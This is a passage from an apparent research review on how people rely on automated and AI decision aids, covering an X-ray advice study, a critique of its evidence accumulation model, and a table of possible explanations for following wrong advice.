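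How people use advice seems to depend on the aid's reliability. *Automated decision aids* (2023) compared aids that were right 75% and 95% of the time in the same kind of task. People mainly used the less reliable aid's advice to guide how they judged the display, but they treated the more reliable aid's advice as evidence for an answer in itself. This direct effect was stronger in people who trusted the aid more. We would expect this pattern if people relied on the aids reasonably, but it doesn't show that they gave the advice the right weight.

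*Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a different result with medical images. In two experiments, 92 people in total agreed or disagreed with advice about whether an X-ray showed a fracture. The advice supposedly came from an AI or from other people and was right about 60–65% of the time. Participants agreed with wrong advice in 26% of cases in the first experiment and 22% in the second. They also rejected correct advice in 18% and 16% of cases, so a large part of these errors probably came from difficulty reading the images.

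In this model, evidence accumulated mostly according to what the X-ray showed. When the advice was wrong, evidence for disagreeing grew much faster than evidence for agreeing. Van Maanen and colleagues attributed the tendency to agree to a head start, because agreeing required less evidence than disagreeing in the model.

The estimates give only weak support to a head start toward agreeing with the advice. It appeared clearly only when the advice was wrong. When the advice was right, agreeing and disagreeing needed almost the same amount of evidence in the first experiment, and disagreeing needed less in the second. In the second experiment's model, then, the incorrect answer needed less evidence whether the advice was right or wrong. A person can't favor the incorrect answer before examining the X-ray, since they don't yet know which answer is incorrect.

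The problem is that the model lets the required amount of evidence depend on whether the advice was right. *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* explains that researchers normally avoid such models because they are circular, since the threshold depends on a fact the person is still trying to discover. Versions without this feature fitted the X-ray data less well. The apparent head start may partly reflect something else, such as hasty errors, since messages during the task urged participants to respond faster.

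Even if a study convincingly showed weaker uptake of evidence against the aid, people might be barely processing the display, misreading it in line with the advice, or reading it correctly but giving each piece of evidence less weight. The model measures how much the data influence people's answers, not what they know about the data. These experiments also involved hundreds or thousands of quick decisions and repeated failures of the aid, whereas an AutoCAMS student spent about half a minute on a diagnosis and encountered one or two failures. To connect the two, researchers could interrupt a few decisions in the air traffic task and ask participants what they had seen and how confident they were.

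Measuring confidence would be especially useful, because misreading and discounting can produce equally fast errors but should feel different to the person making them. Manzey and colleagues asked students how much they trusted the aid. They also asked about the final diagnosis, but not how sure the students were of it. The table gives the most likely result under each explanation when someone follows wrong advice after a complete check.

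| Explanation | Time on the contradicting data | Report immediately afterwards | Confidence in the decision | What should reduce errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting | Normal or longer | Correct | Usually lowered by the conflict | Less trust in the aid |
| Expectation-driven misreading | Normal | Wrong, and in line with the advice | High | Reading the data before seeing the advice |
| Reasonable reliance after reading | Longer if a second look is cheap | Correct | Moderate, depending on the strength of the data | Clearer data or a less reliable aid |
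| Reasonable reliance before reading | Short | Poor | High, based on the aid's record | A less reliable aid or costlier mistakes |
| Overload | Rushed or long | Vague about many details | Low | Fewer demands during the check |
| Poor understanding | Often long | Correct value, wrong meaning | Low, unless the person has a mistaken idea of the system | Better knowledge of the system |
| Shared responsibility | Short or routine | Poor | No clear prediction | Making the person alone answerable |
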